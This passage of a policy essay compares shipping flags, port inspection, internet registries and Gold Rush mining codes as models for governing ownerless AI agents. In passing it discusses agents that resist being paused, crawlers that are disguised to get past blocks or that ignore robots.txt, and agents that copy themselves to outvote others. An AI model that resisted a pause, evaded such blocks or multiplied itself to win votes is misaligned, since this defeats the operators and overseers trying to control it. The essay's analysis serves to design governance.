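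If states copied this rule for AI, an agent registered in a distant country could leave its victims in a similar position. States are not obliged to copy it. They could give each agent a flag that identifies a responsible state without excluding the jurisdiction of others. This would keep the useful part of the arrangement, although registering states would have less to sell to registrants.

### Tankers under false flags

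Western sanctions on Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan oil have created a large fleet of mostly old tankers with obscure owners and doubtful insurance. By December 2025 the European Union had listed almost 600 vessels, which it bars from its ports and from a range of services. Under pressure from governments, many open registries expelled the listed ships. Some moved to laxer registries, and others claimed flags that no state had given them. Fraudsters ran registries in the names of countries that had not authorised them, and Guyana repeatedly disowned ships that claimed its flag.

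The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a Helsinki research group, counted 90 tankers carrying Russian oil under false flags in September 2025, about six times as many as in December 2024. Counts of all tankers involved in evasion range from several hundred to well over a thousand, depending on how the analyst defines evasion, so the growth in false flags is more informative than any total.

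In April 2025, for example, Estonia stopped the tanker *Kiwala*, which it believed had no valid flag. Inspectors found 40 deficiencies, more than half of them in the ship's papers, and it left about two weeks later. French forces boarded it off Saint-Nazaire in September, when it was called *Boracay* and claimed the flag of Benin, but it soon sailed on again.

A false flag carries some legal risk. Under Article 110 of the Convention, a warship may board a vessel on the high seas if it reasonably suspects that the vessel has no nationality, although lawyers disagree about what more it may do. In December 2025 the US Coast Guard pursued a tanker called *Bella 1*, which Washington regarded as stateless. During the chase the crew painted a Russian flag on the hull, and the ship appeared on Russia's register as *Marinera*. American forces still seized it in January 2026. Few states could have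 done this, and most ships under false flags have faced nothing similar.

Unlike an AI agent, a tanker has a hull that can carry a permanent identification number. Since 1996 large merchant ships have had to carry one from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, and the number stays the same through every change of name, owner and flag. France could tell from this number that the *Boracay* was the old *Kiwala*. The number is still open to fraud, and some tankers have broadcast the numbers of ships scrapped years ago.

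### Inspection in port

The most successful repair returned to the medieval method. In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker under the Liberian flag, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil. European governments could not supervise Liberia's registry, but ships under every flag came to their ports, where they had full territorial authority. In January 1982 the maritime authorities of fourteen countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control. It now covers most of coastal Europe and Canada, though its members suspended Russia in 2022.

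The Memorandum is an agreement between agencies, not a treaty. Its inspectors apply existing IMO and International Labour Organization conventions rather than safety rules of its own. They give ships from countries outside those conventions "no more favourable treatment", so an owner gains nothing in these ports by choosing a flag state that refused to sign them. An inspector who finds a serious hazard detains the ship until the owner fixes the problem. For a ship under a flag with a bad record, a third detention within three years leads to a ban from every port in the region.

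Inspectors can't examine every ship, so since 2011 they have sorted ships by risk. A shared database scores each ship on its type and age, its record of deficiencies and detentions, and the records of its flag, its operating company and the firm that certified it. High-risk ships are due for inspection every five to six months, ordinary ships every ten to twelve, and low-risk ships every two to three years. A flag with a good record therefore saves shipowners time and money.

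The grading of flags uses a simple statistical test over three years of inspections. The Memorandum takes a detention rate of 7% as its yardstick. If N is the number of inspections of a flag's ships, the flag goes on the black list when detentions exceed

0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

and on the white list when they fall below the same expression with both plus signs changed to minus. After 100 inspections, 12 detentions put a flag on the black list and 2 or fewer put it on the white list. After 1,000 inspections the black list begins at 84, or 8.4%, because a large sample leaves less room for bad luck. Flags with fewer than 30 inspections get no grade.

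This made a good inspection record a selling point for open registries. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have spent years on the white list, and both advertise it. Inspectors detained ships in about 9.5% of inspections in 2000, and in recent years in around 4% of roughly 17,000 inspections a year. Part of the fall may reflect changes in which ships inspectors choose. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) used Swedish data from 1996 to 2001 and found 63% fewer deficiencies at a ship's next inspection. A ship that did unusually badly once would probably improve somewhat by chance, but the effect is large enough to suggest that inspection works.

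Port inspection works only on ships that come to port. A tanker that loads in Russia and unloads in India may pass within sight of Denmark without meeting an inspector under the Paris Memorandum. Inspection also checks a ship's condition and documents much better than its conduct, since the inspector sees the ship on one day and relies on records for the rest of the voyage. New or very small flags have too few inspections to be graded, which helps ships that change flag every few months.

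The Memorandum covers ships, but states could apply its method to AI agents. An agent has to run somewhere, so its host is the nearest thing to a port. States with many data centres could agree to require the same documents from every agent that rents computing power there, wherever its owner registered it, and to inspect agents from registries with bad records more often. A registry that accepted anyone would then give owners little advantage. Detention would transfer worst, because an agent stopped on one host could still be running on another. Sealed processors like those of the Spore.fun agents would also defeat an inspection.

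### Ships with nobody aboard

Shipping, the industry that has gone furthest with the flag rule, now faces a version of the AI problem, and it has kept a principal even for ships that steer themselves. The IMO's code for autonomous ships took effect on 1 July 2026. The code is voluntary, and the IMO does not plan a binding version until the 2030s. It covers ships that operate to varying degrees without direct human control, while people in a remote operations centre watch video, radar and position data and can take over. The IMO's working groups had already agreed in 2023 that every such ship should have a human master, who need not be aboard.

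The master may be in one country, the flag in another and the records in a third. In *Access to the Logbook* (2026), published on *EJIL: Talk!*, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, Cedric Pfeiler examines how this affects Article 94. International courts have read Article 94 as a duty of due diligence: a flag state must do its utmost but need not succeed. Pfeiler divides the duty into making rules, monitoring whether the ship keeps them, and enforcing them. Monitoring and enforcement now require data, such as the ship's position and maintenance history, that travels by satellite to servers that may be outside the flag state.

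A flag state could require by contract that the company holding the data hand it over. Pfeiler argues that this is not enough, because a flag state has to be able to expect access, and only agreements between states can secure that. The argument seems right, because the contract would be least reliable after a serious accident, when the company has most to hide and the state where the servers are located may have its own investigation. It also weakens the claim that existing law needs no additions. If a flag state needs new agreements to read the records of a ship, a physical object it has surveyed, a state that registers AI agents will need them more.

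Port inspectors will have trouble too. On an ordinary ship they question officers and can ask the crew to run a fire drill. On an uncrewed ship they will mostly need to check software and logs, and they will need the cooperation of an operations centre that may be outside the port state's territory.

### Argentina's bill for companies run by AI

Argentina may be the first country to offer AI agents something like a flag. President Javier Milei's government has sent Congress a new General Companies Law to replace the one in force since 1972. According to *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026), the law would create a "non-human corporation" run by AI agents or robots. The company could sign contracts and hold assets in its own name, and human shareholders would be optional.

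Even the most autonomous format, a structure recorded on a blockchain, requires humans in two roles. A legal representative must carry out any act that requires a person's signature, and a promoter has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. Stanciuc concludes that the plan depends on humans more than Milei's pitch suggests. But the obligations at formation may be only a few bills. If the agent commits a large fraud three years later, the promoter's liability may not cover the victim's loss, and the duty to sign documents does not obviously make the representative pay for it.

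The bill has had a difficult passage. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister defending it, told senators in June that there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, 2026). A Senate committee heard twelve more speakers on 11 August (Senado de la Nación, *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General de Sociedades*, 2026). The company lawyer Ricardo Nissen told the committee that the bill served only to limit business owners' liability. Matías Álvarez, head of the state's financial intelligence unit, replied in effect that the rules against money laundering would stay as strong as before.

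Later that month the government decided to amend the bill, chiefly its provisions on automated companies (El Día, *Reformar las reformas*, 2026). The bill is also not among the eleven matters Milei put before Congress for its extraordinary sessions in December (Perfil, *Milei convocó a sesiones extraordinarias en el Congreso*, 2026). Congress may consider only listed matters in such sessions, so the bill cannot pass this year unless Milei adds it.

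If the bill passes in roughly its original form, it could well work as an open registry. Its supporters want foreign business. Diario Panorama's *La sociedad automatizada es lo que Argentina necesita* (2026) presents the bill as a way to make Argentina attractive for digital investment, and the blockchain lawyer Sebastián Heredia Querro told the Senate committee that entrepreneurs were leaving for places with laws like Delaware's. Other countries would probably recognise the companies by default. *How to Count AIs* notes that, under American conflict-of-laws rules, the law of the place of incorporation determines whether a corporation exists and what it can do, subject to limits that other states impose. An Argentine company with no human owner could then rent servers in Virginia, much as a Liberian-flagged ship can dock in Rotterdam.

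Whether that would be bad depends on Argentina's supervision and on those limits. An agent with an Argentine company number, a named representative and assets in its own name is easier to sue than one with only a crypto wallet. But a person who signed for hundreds of companies, as nominee directors do for shell companies today, would still satisfy the letter of the bill. Argentina would collect the fees, while most of the victims would live elsewhere. Countries that host the agents could respond as the Paris ports did, by requiring proof of insurance or a solvent guarantor before such a company could rent computing power.

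Registration would still be voluntary in practice. A ship without a flag risks being boarded by any navy and struggles to find insurance or a port. An unregistered agent currently loses very little, so those most likely to cause harm have the least reason to register.

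## Second view: keep a registry and refuse service, as internet bodies do

The second view is that refusing service to unregistered agents would be enough to constrain them. Somebody keeps a shared record of agents, and the hosts, payment companies and websites that agents depend on turn away any agent that is missing from the record or has a bad entry in it. An agent would then have more to lose by being unregistered, without any need for a state to answer for it or a court to find its owner. The internet's naming and security systems have worked in roughly this way for decades, with little law behind them.

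### Proposals for registering agents

Ball's proposal in Hyperdimensional relies on ownerless agents needing to earn enough to pay for their computing power. Ball expects governments to want to ban such agents, but thinks a full ban would be a mistake because it would push agents that could have earned money legally into crime. Ball instead proposes a registry to identify them. Lawful agents could trade, with limits on buying property or operating machinery. Companies would blacklist criminal agents and freeze their assets.

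Ball leaves open what the identifier should attach to. If it attaches to a model family, crimes by some copies could get every ownerless copy blacklisted. Ball suggests this would give the AI systems that increasingly do AI companies' research a reason to align their successors well. Blacklisting every ownerless copy would also punish agents that had done nothing wrong, and an agent that expects to suffer for other copies' crimes has less reason to avoid committing crimes itself. If the identifier attaches to a single running copy, the agent may be able to shed a bad record by starting another copy.

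*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties an AI's actions to a human, from "thick" identity, which identifies the AI itself as a lasting unit that can respond to incentives. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) describes a registered company for AI agents, called an "A-corp". The government issues the company a secure digital key, which its agents use to identify themselves. The company holds the agents' computing power and capital, which can be legally confiscated, and sharing these resources is supposed to make the agents organise their own internal governance. This is a good answer to the copying problem, because copying an agent's code does not copy its money.

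A third scheme borrows from medieval dog law. Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026) gives the abstract of an article by Seán Boddy of Harvard Law School and co-authors. The article sorts agents by how dangerous they are and how closely they are tied to an owner, with a Pomeranian at one extreme and a wolf at the other. An agent with a principal would wear a "digital collar", an identifier showing its capabilities and who is responsible for it. An agent without a principal could incorporate, and would need assets or insurance before it could use the open network. Boddy and colleagues hope that agents without principals would choose to incorporate, because they would otherwise have no access.

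Officials enforced the original Charter of the Forest, issued in England in 1217. Every third year they checked that dogs in the royal forest had three claws missing from a forefoot, cut so that the dogs could not chase the king's deer. The owner of an uncut dog paid three shillings. The modern version also needs someone to check, but network operators now carry traffic without checking whether a person or an agent sent it. The restriction on access that is meant to push wild agents to incorporate therefore does not yet exist.

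According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026), the legal scholar Wulf Kaal argues that an agent would care about its record because it could lose the reputation it has earned. Under certain conditions, this can discourage misconduct. It can also make accepting a temporary pause better for the agent than resisting, if the agent keeps its record and whatever it needs to resume. The prospect of an indefinite pause weakens this incentive and can reverse it.

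Both effects weaken if an agent may lose its record wrongly, through a mistake or because somebody profits from destroying it. Suppose a record is worth 100 to an agent and a fraud would bring in 60. If the agent has a 90% chance of losing its record after a fraud and a 10% chance of losing it while honest, the fraud adds 80 to its expected loss, which is more than it would gain. If honest agents lose their records 40% of the time, the fraud adds only 50, and the agent does better by cheating. A registry that often removes honest agents' records could therefore make fraud worthwhile even if it catches nearly every fraud.

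### Rough consensus and one man's list

The people who built the internet had no power to make anyone follow their standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which still writes most of them, is open to anyone. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains how it makes decisions by quoting a 1992 talk in which the engineer Dave Clark rejected "kings, presidents and voting" in favour of "rough consensus and running code". Participants sometimes hum so that the chair can gauge opinion without counting hands. A group can override an objector only after dealing with the objection on its merits, so a hundred people in favour and five against may still fall short of rough consensus. The running code test is whether people build the standard and it works.

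Keeping a registry and refusing service is enough where everyone wants the same result. A computer that doesn't follow the standard for sending data can't exchange it with the others, so its owner has good reason to comply. The method gives much less protection against someone who gains by breaking the rules.

Names and numbers needed a list as well as standards, because two computers cannot use the same address. In 1972 Jon Postel, then a graduate student in California, proposed that a "czar (me?)" hand out one set of numbers and publish the list. Postel did this kind of work for the next 26 years, most of it at the University of Southern California with Joyce Reynolds. Their operation became known as the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, or IANA. The US Department of Defense paid for it.

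The most important list was the root zone, a short file naming the operator of each top-level domain, such as .com or .fr. Computers called root servers publish copies of it, and other computers consult them to find a site. Anyone can set up a rival root, and some people have, but hardly anyone can reach a name that is missing from the usual root. The keeper of the file could therefore exclude all of a country's sites without having any power over the people in that country.

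Postel (1994), in *Domain Name System Structure and Delegation*, set out in seven pages how to use this power. Each domain had one designated manager, who was a trustee for the global internet community and, for a country domain, the nation as well. Postel wrote that managers should think about responsibilities and service, not "rights" and "ownership". They had to apply the same rules to every applicant, whether or not the applicant bought anything else from them. IANA could take a domain away after persistent technical problems, but it would intervene in a dispute without everyone's agreement only if a manager had substantially misbehaved.

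Postel also kept IANA out of as many decisions as possible. If two people claimed the same name, the registry would only give each the other's contact details. To avoid deciding what counts as a country, Postel used the International Organization for Standardization's existing list. An AI registry could likewise record which agent is which and leave courts to decide which agents are criminals.

### The redirection of January 1998

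These arrangements ran smoothly for more than a decade while names were worth little, but once names became valuable, nobody was sure who was in charge. In 1995 the US government let Network Solutions, the contractor that ran .com, charge $50 a year for a name, and other companies soon wanted to sell names in domains of their own. In 1997 one of them asked Network Solutions to add about 530 new top-level domains to the root. Network Solutions replied that it could act only on IANA's instructions. IANA denied having authority over Network Solutions and said it could not create new domains without a consensus of the internet community. The National Science Foundation, which supervised the contract, then told Network Solutions not to add any.

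In late January 1998 Postel emailed the operators of several root servers and asked them to copy the root file from IANA's server instead of from Network Solutions'. No contract obliged them to comply, but most did. The two files were identical, so users noticed nothing. Tech Monitor reported that five servers switched, while Wired put the number at eight. Postel could then, in principle, have added new domains without Network Solutions' cooperation.

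Gilmore (2025), in *Jon Postel's papers*, says Postel acted because he feared that Network Solutions would refuse to load seven new domains. John Gilmore sat with Postel on the board of the Internet Society and belonged to a group of almost a hundred companies that wanted to sell names in those domains. He is openly partisan and calls Network Solutions corrupt, but his explanation fits the events better than Postel's public claim that he was testing whether the system could cope with a change of management.

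The US government had not known about the plan. *History of unannounced changes to the DNS core* (Donelan, 2003) reproduces a press report in which Becky Burr of the Commerce Department said, "We're very concerned." Ira Magaziner, President Clinton's adviser on internet policy, telephoned Postel and told him to reverse the change, and he did. Magaziner later said in an interview that Postel had suggested the word "test" during the call to save face, according to a contributor to an internet history mailing list who has the interview on tape (*anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?*).

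It is unclear which law, if any, Postel would have broken by refusing, but the government funded IANA, and his university was on the call. The early internet depended more on the state than its engineers liked to think. The root-server operators trusted Postel enough to move much of the root in a few days, but he moved it back after one call from an official.

### ICANN and the end of American oversight

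The Commerce Department published a plan to reorganise the system just after the redirection, and a revised version in June. It called for a private non-profit corporation to take over. Postel and a lawyer set up the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, ICANN, to fill the role. Postel was to be its chief technology officer but died on 16 October 1998, days before its creation.

Network Solutions, the largest company ICANN was meant to govern, then refused to recognise its authority or pay it, and any new AI registry should expect the same kind of resistance. ICANN lived on donations and loans from technology companies. Network Solutions gave way in November 1999, after a year of pressure from the Commerce Department, which controlled the company's contract.

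ICANN's power since then has come from a chain of contracts. Under the 1999 agreements, Network Solutions accepted .com names only from sellers that ICANN had accredited, and those sellers had to bind their customers to ICANN's dispute policy. A trademark owner can use that policy to take a name from a squatter in another country without going to court. The World Intellectual Property Organization, the largest of the bodies that hear these cases, now receives more than 6,000 a year. A registry can thus impose a rule of conduct and provide a way to settle disputes without a treaty, if people need strongly enough to be listed in it.

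The US government kept a veto over changes to the root. In 2014 it offered to give this up, but refused to accept any plan that put a government-led or intergovernmental body in its place, according to Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance*. Four American states sued to stop the handover, and a federal court in Texas ruled against them. The contract expired on 1 October 2016. On 20 October NTIA, the Commerce Department agency in charge, released Verisign, Network Solutions' successor, from having to get its approval before changing the root file, according to NTIA's *Quarterly Report on the Transition* (2016). The registry had needed a government's protection for 18 years. ICANN is still a Californian corporation and is subject to American courts.

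ICANN has also been reluctant to use its power to punish. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Ukraine's government asked ICANN to remove Russia's domains from the root. ICANN refused within days, saying that its mission did not include sanctions. That neutrality is probably why rival governments still use the same root, and an AI registry that ran its own blacklist would lack it.

### How browser makers put DigiNotar out of business

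The internet's harshest refusals come from companies that use the registries. When a browser opens a bank's website, it checks a certificate that shows the site belongs to the bank. A company called a certificate authority signs the certificate. Each browser or operating system comes with a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts, and its maker can remove any of them.

DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued certificates for many Dutch government websites. In June 2011 an intruder broke into its systems and later issued at least 531 false certificates for 344 domain names, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. The full number will never be known because the intruder deleted log files, according to *DigiNotar (2011)*, a case note from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre. DigiNotar found and revoked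 some of the certificates in July but didn't tell any browser maker. By the end of the month it thought it had contained the breach.

It had missed a certificate for google.com. The Dutch security firm Fox-IT, which investigated, found that somebody had used the certificate for weeks to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran. This probably exposed their email and passwords. The fraud was discovered because Google's browser, Chrome, had a built-in list of the certificates Google really used. Chrome warned a user in Iran, who asked about the warning on a public forum, and on 28 August the false certificate was posted online.

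Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, withdrew their trust within days. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* gave three reasons: DigiNotar had failed to notify Mozilla, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and attackers were using them. Mozilla contrasted this with an incident earlier that year at Comodo, a much larger authority, which reported its false certificates at once and kept its place on the list. Other authorities could infer from the two cases that they should report a breach immediately.

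At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla first spared the certificates that DigiNotar issued for official websites. It removed them too when the government, after an audit, could no longer vouch for them. Browsers might still have accepted any DigiNotar certificates that another authority had countersigned, so Mozilla (2011) issued an update on 6 September that marked DigiNotar as explicitly distrusted. A Dutch court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September, as Virus Bulletin's *Diginotar declared bankrupt* (2011) reported, just over three weeks after the google.com certificate became public.

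No regulator ordered the browser makers to act. The case met all the conditions for a collective sanction unusually well. A handful of companies controlled access to nearly every user, and each wanted to protect its own customers. The proof was a file that anyone could check. DigiNotar could not easily return under another name, because a new authority has to pass audits before browser makers will list it. There are more AI hosts than browser makers, and they have less reason to join a collective sanction.

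DigiNotar was also small. In 2017 Google decided to stop trusting certificates from Symantec, which had issued about 30% of those in use in 2015. Google phased the change in until October 2018 to give websites time to replace their certificates. The equivalent for AI might be a misbehaving agent built on a model that millions of businesses use, and hosts would hesitate to refuse every copy of that model.

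### Routing security

Internet traffic crosses many networks, whose operators tell neighbouring networks which addresses they can reach. Operators traditionally accepted these claims without checking them. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom, trying to block YouTube within Pakistan, told networks abroad that it could reach YouTube's addresses, and much of the world lost access to the site for about two hours.

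The remedy combines a registry with refusal of service. The holder of a block of addresses signs a record saying which network may announce them, and other networks drop any announcement that contradicts it. The five regional bodies that hand out addresses began offering these records in 2011 and 2012. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the records did not cover half of the routes for IPv4, the older and still dominant type of address, until May 2024.

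Operators were slow to check each other's routes because they pay for checks that mainly protect other networks. Progress came when the largest carriers began checking. Kentik, a network-monitoring company, found that a bad route now spreads only a third to a half as far as a normal one. Checking can therefore work without every network taking part, which is encouraging for AI, where a few cloud companies own much of the computing power.

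But as more networks act on the registry, a false entry does more damage. In January 2024 an intruder logged in to Orange Spain's account at the European address registry using its weak password and created false records for Orange's own addresses. Networks around the world then rejected Orange's traffic, and its customers lost service for around three hours. If hosts automatically refused every agent on a shared blacklist, a criminal who broke into the list could shut down a competitor's agents by adding them to it.

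### The paralysis of AFRINIC

AFRINIC, a non-profit company in Mauritius, is the internet address registry for Africa. Between 2013 and 2016 it gave about 6.2 million IPv4 addresses to Cloud Innovation, a company registered in the Seychelles. The world was running out of IPv4 addresses, and this block was soon worth well over $100 million. AFRINIC later concluded that Cloud Innovation was breaking its agreement with the registry, partly by using addresses outside Africa, and moved in 2021 to take the block back.

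Cloud Innovation denied the breach and sued. In July 2021 a Mauritian court froze AFRINIC's bank accounts, which left it struggling to pay its staff. Further lawsuits held up elections to its board, which lost its quorum in 2022. In September 2023 the court put a receiver in charge. The receiver annulled an election in June 2025 after a dispute over proxy votes, and members elected a new board that September.

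Addresses that AFRINIC had already given out kept working throughout, so a registry can fail as an organisation while its records stay in use. But for three years AFRINIC had no functioning board to make policy, and Cloud Innovation kept its addresses. An audit also found that insiders or their associates had misappropriated millions of addresses. Postel's principle that nobody owns a place in the registry is hard to maintain when members can rent or sell their addresses for large sums. Where a registry is incorporated also matters, because a single national court could immobilise the address authority for a continent.

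### Crawlers that ignore robots.txt

The weakest of the internet's rules is robots.txt, a text file that website owners have used since 1994 to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which parts of a site to leave alone. The IETF made it a formal standard in 2022 but warned that it does not control access. Crawlers give their own names, and the file works only if they read it and comply.

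Search engines mostly complied, because site owners wanted to appear in search results and both sides gained. But AI companies collect pages to train models or answer questions, often without sending the site any visitors. TollBit, which sells publishers tools for charging AI crawlers and so has an interest in the subject, found that the share of AI bots' requests that ignored robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025.

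Some intermediaries now refuse service on site owners' behalf. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025. A month later, it accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawler as an ordinary browser to get past such blocks. Perplexity disputed the accusation. Blocks that rely on a crawler's declared name will mainly stop crawlers that identify themselves accurately.

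### Identity standards for agents

Engineers have since developed many ways for an agent to prove something about itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* reviews most of the standards below and concludes that they can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

| Standard | What another party can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP), with OAuth 2.1 | Which tools and data someone has allowed the agent to use |
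| Agent2Agent (A2A) | What the agent says it can do, from a published "Agent Card" |
| SPIFFE | Which program is running inside an organisation's systems |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Which account the agent holds in a company's directory |
| Web Bot Auth | Which operator signed a request to a website |
| ERC-8004 | The agent's entry on a blockchain and other users' feedback about it |

ERC-8004 comes closest to what Kaal has in mind because it lets an agent carry its reputation from one service to another. It is the only one designed to work for an agent without an owner. Hu and Fangting expect control over such agents to move to the edges of the blockchain, where websites can delist them, issuers of digital dollars can freeze their funds and data suppliers can refuse them service. They call this quarantine rather than culling.

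Software counts suggest wide uptake but reveal little about identity. Anthropic, which created MCP, reported more than 10,000 active public servers using it in December 2025. The security company Astrix found that only 8.5% of the more than 5,000 MCP servers it examined that year used OAuth, while more than half relied on long-lived passwords or keys that anyone who copies them can use. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by a group of academic researchers, found that only seven of 30 prominent agents published stable names and network addresses that websites could use to verify them. These figures are about a year old, and better methods have probably spread since. *Law at the Speed of AI* still reports, in late 2026, that agents are working inside most organisations without official approval.

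Companies adopt these standards to keep control of their own agents, much as network operators adopt data standards to stay connected. The second view depends on companies also demanding identification from everyone else's agents, which few do yet.

### Anonymity

A registry that traces agents to people has to identify those people. Ball accepts this and would give human users unique identifiers too, but wants to protect anonymous speech. Someone with a social-media account could prove that a human runs it without revealing who they are. People doing something more dangerous, such as renting large-scale computing power or ordering synthetic DNA, would have to identify themselves.

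The domain-name system took a blunter approach. For years, anyone who registered a name had to supply an address and telephone number, which ICANN's rules made public so that trademark owners could find squatters. Spammers and stalkers could use these details too, and dishonest registrants gave false ones. Companies that sell domain names hid most of the data in 2018, when the European Union's privacy law took effect. An AI registry could keep names private from the start and release them only on a court's order.

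That would protect honest users from the public but not from the government that controls the court. It would also do little about false identities. Hu and Fangting observe that each new privilege for verified humans makes a false identity more valuable, so a stricter registry would attract better forgers.

### Who watches the registry

Ball's earlier Hyperdimensional essay, *On Private Governance*, argued for letting private bodies work out rules for AI under government oversight. Ball's reasons were that nobody yet knows the right rules, that private bodies can change theirs quickly, and that they cannot imprison anyone who disobeys. The last point is true but understates their power, since DigiNotar lost its business in three weeks without a hearing.

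One reader of Mozilla's announcement, Ken Dawber, complained that it had acted as "judge, jury and executioner" and had punished DigiNotar's innocent customers. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Firefox, and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. The urgency justified the decision, but users had little choice once the other main browsers had done the same. An agent that every large cloud company refused would be in DigiNotar's position. Kaal's argument also gives a practical reason for an appeal process, since agents that expect unfair treatment have less reason to behave.

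Ball doubts that the American government could run an agent registry competently or that the public would trust it to, and suggests giving the job to a start-up or non-profit that may not exist yet. AFRINIC shows what can happen to a non-profit whose entries become valuable. One safeguard is to divide the work as the internet does. There has to be a single authoritative list of names, or two agents could claim the same identity, but several companies can decide separately whom to refuse, as browser makers do. If one company refuses an agent by mistake, others can still serve it. The drawbacks are that a guilty agent may also find a company willing to serve it, and that each company will write its refusal rules with its own customers in mind.

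## Third view: let participants write the rules, as California gold miners did

A registry identifies agents but doesn't set rules for what they may do. On the third view, those already active in a new domain should write the rules, because they can make workable ones sooner than any state. They know the work and suffer from the disorder, and they can start without a treaty. California's gold miners were writing codes within two years of the first discovery. Congress took eighteen years to pass a mining law, and the International Seabed Authority has spent three decades on its own code.

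### AgentCity

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, April 2026) applies the idea to agents that belong to different people and work together over the internet. No company can rewrite the instructions of another company's agent, so in this scheme the agents make their own working rules, under a constitution that humans write and agents cannot change.

An agent needs five sponsors to propose a way of dividing up a job. The agents debate the proposal and then rank all the options. Each has one vote, whatever its wealth or reputation, and at least 60% must take part. The winner is the option that beats the most others head to head. Software checks it against the constitution and turns it into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out its own terms. Agents then bid for the work. Every agent, along with anything it creates, has a registered human owner. A human panel judges whether an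 agent has broken the rules, and if so can freeze it, lower its reputation or take part of the deposit behind it.

The deposit deters an agent from cheating only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. If the deposit is 1,000, the panel takes half of it, and the chance of detection is 40%, the expected penalty is 200, so a fraud worth 300 would still be profitable.

Voting can be abused too, because an owner who registers a hundred agents gets a hundred votes. Deposits make this expensive, and software would flag agents whose rankings look too alike. But Ruan and Zhang concede that small groups, or groups that coordinate only on important votes, may escape notice, and that their design offers no defence if the human panel is corrupt and most of the agents are hostile.

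AgentCity does not provide for ownerless agents, because its penalties fall on owners. There is also little evidence yet that it works. Ruan and Zhang planned to run 200 agents for 200 rounds, but their April paper reports only five-agent pilots. In September, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) still described AgentCity as having no completed evaluation. The evidence for letting participants write the rules comes mostly from the gold fields and smaller experiments with AI.

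### California without a mining law

James Marshall found gold on 24 January 1848, while American troops occupied California, and Mexico ceded the territory nine days later. On 12 February the military governor, Colonel Richard Mason, abolished the Mexican rules for acquiring mines. Clay and Wright write in *Gold Rush Legacy* (2012) that Mason wanted to protect landowners, because Mexican law let miners claim minerals under private land. He did not replace the rules, and American law had no procedure for acquiring a mine on public land.

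Mason could hardly have enforced a mining law anyway. A soldier earned $7 a month and could make far more by deserting. Umbeck (*The California Gold Rush*, 1977) reports that the number of soldiers in California fell from about 1,059 in April 1847 to about 660 in 1848, although Mason discharged some at the end of the war.

At first the miners needed few rules. By the end of 1848 there were at most 10,000 of them, spread over more than 10,000 square miles, and anyone who felt crowded could move upstream. By custom, a tool left in a hole meant its owner was coming back. The rush then brought California's population to about 107,000 by the end of 1849, and miners who had worked alone found strangers digging beside them. Somebody would call a meeting, and the miners would elect a chairman and vote on a district's boundaries and rules.

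Historians and economists who study these camps do not discuss AI, so the parallels with agents are inferences.

### The code of Jackass Gulch

Umbeck gives the code of Jackass Gulch as a typical early example. It had six articles:

- **Size.** A person could hold one claim by occupying it, and it could be no more than 100 feet square.
- **Transfer.** A miner could buy further claims, but needed a bill of sale. Two people with no interest in the deal had to certify that the signature and the price were genuine.
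- **Disputes.** A jury of five decided any question about size or transfer.
- **Marking.** The holder had to post a notice on the ground and renew it every ten days until there was enough water to wash the dirt.
- **Work.** Once there was enough water, a holder who stayed away for five days lost the claim, unless sickness, an accident or something similar was to blame.
- **Territory.** The rules applied in Jackass and Soldier gulches and their tributaries.

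These few sentences cover most of the functions an institution needs. The notice identified the holder, neighbours could see who was absent, and the jury settled arguments. The sanction is the cleverest part because whoever enforced the rule got the claim. Once a miner had forfeited a claim, anyone could "jump" it, or take it over, and the other miners would not help the old holder get it back. Hosts would get no such reward for turning away a fraudulent agent.

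Later codes were more elaborate. The Kelsey district's 1856 code had thirteen articles. It gave the discoverer of new ground an extra claim, allowed only miners to serve as jurors, and appointed a recorder, who charged a dollar to register a claim and 50 cents to register a sale.

Clay and Wright counted the provisions in 52 codes from 1850 to 1852:

| Provision | Codes that included it |
|---|---|
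| Size of a claim | 52 |
| Number of claims a person could hold by occupation | 47 |
| Duty to work the claim | 42 |
| A recorder | 42 |
| Sale or transfer | 36 |
| Marking the claim | 30 |
| Settling disputes | 24 |
| Restrictions on foreign miners | 8 |
| How to change the rules | 1 |

Fewer than half of the codes dealt with disputes. Clay and Wright think the miners wrote the codes to add to customs that everyone already knew, which would explain the gaps. AI agents from different companies could not rely on shared customs and would need a longer set of written rules.

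The miners amended a code by holding another meeting, so latecomers could outvote the people who had arrived first. One man recalled a river bar where the first arrivals had taken generous claims. A crowd of latecomers outvoted them, cut claims to forty feet and let miners choose new ones in order of arrival. Umbeck found only one case in which outsiders outnumbered a whole district like this. It could happen much more often among AI agents, because an agent that is losing a vote may be able to make more copies of itself.

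### Why miners agreed on shares

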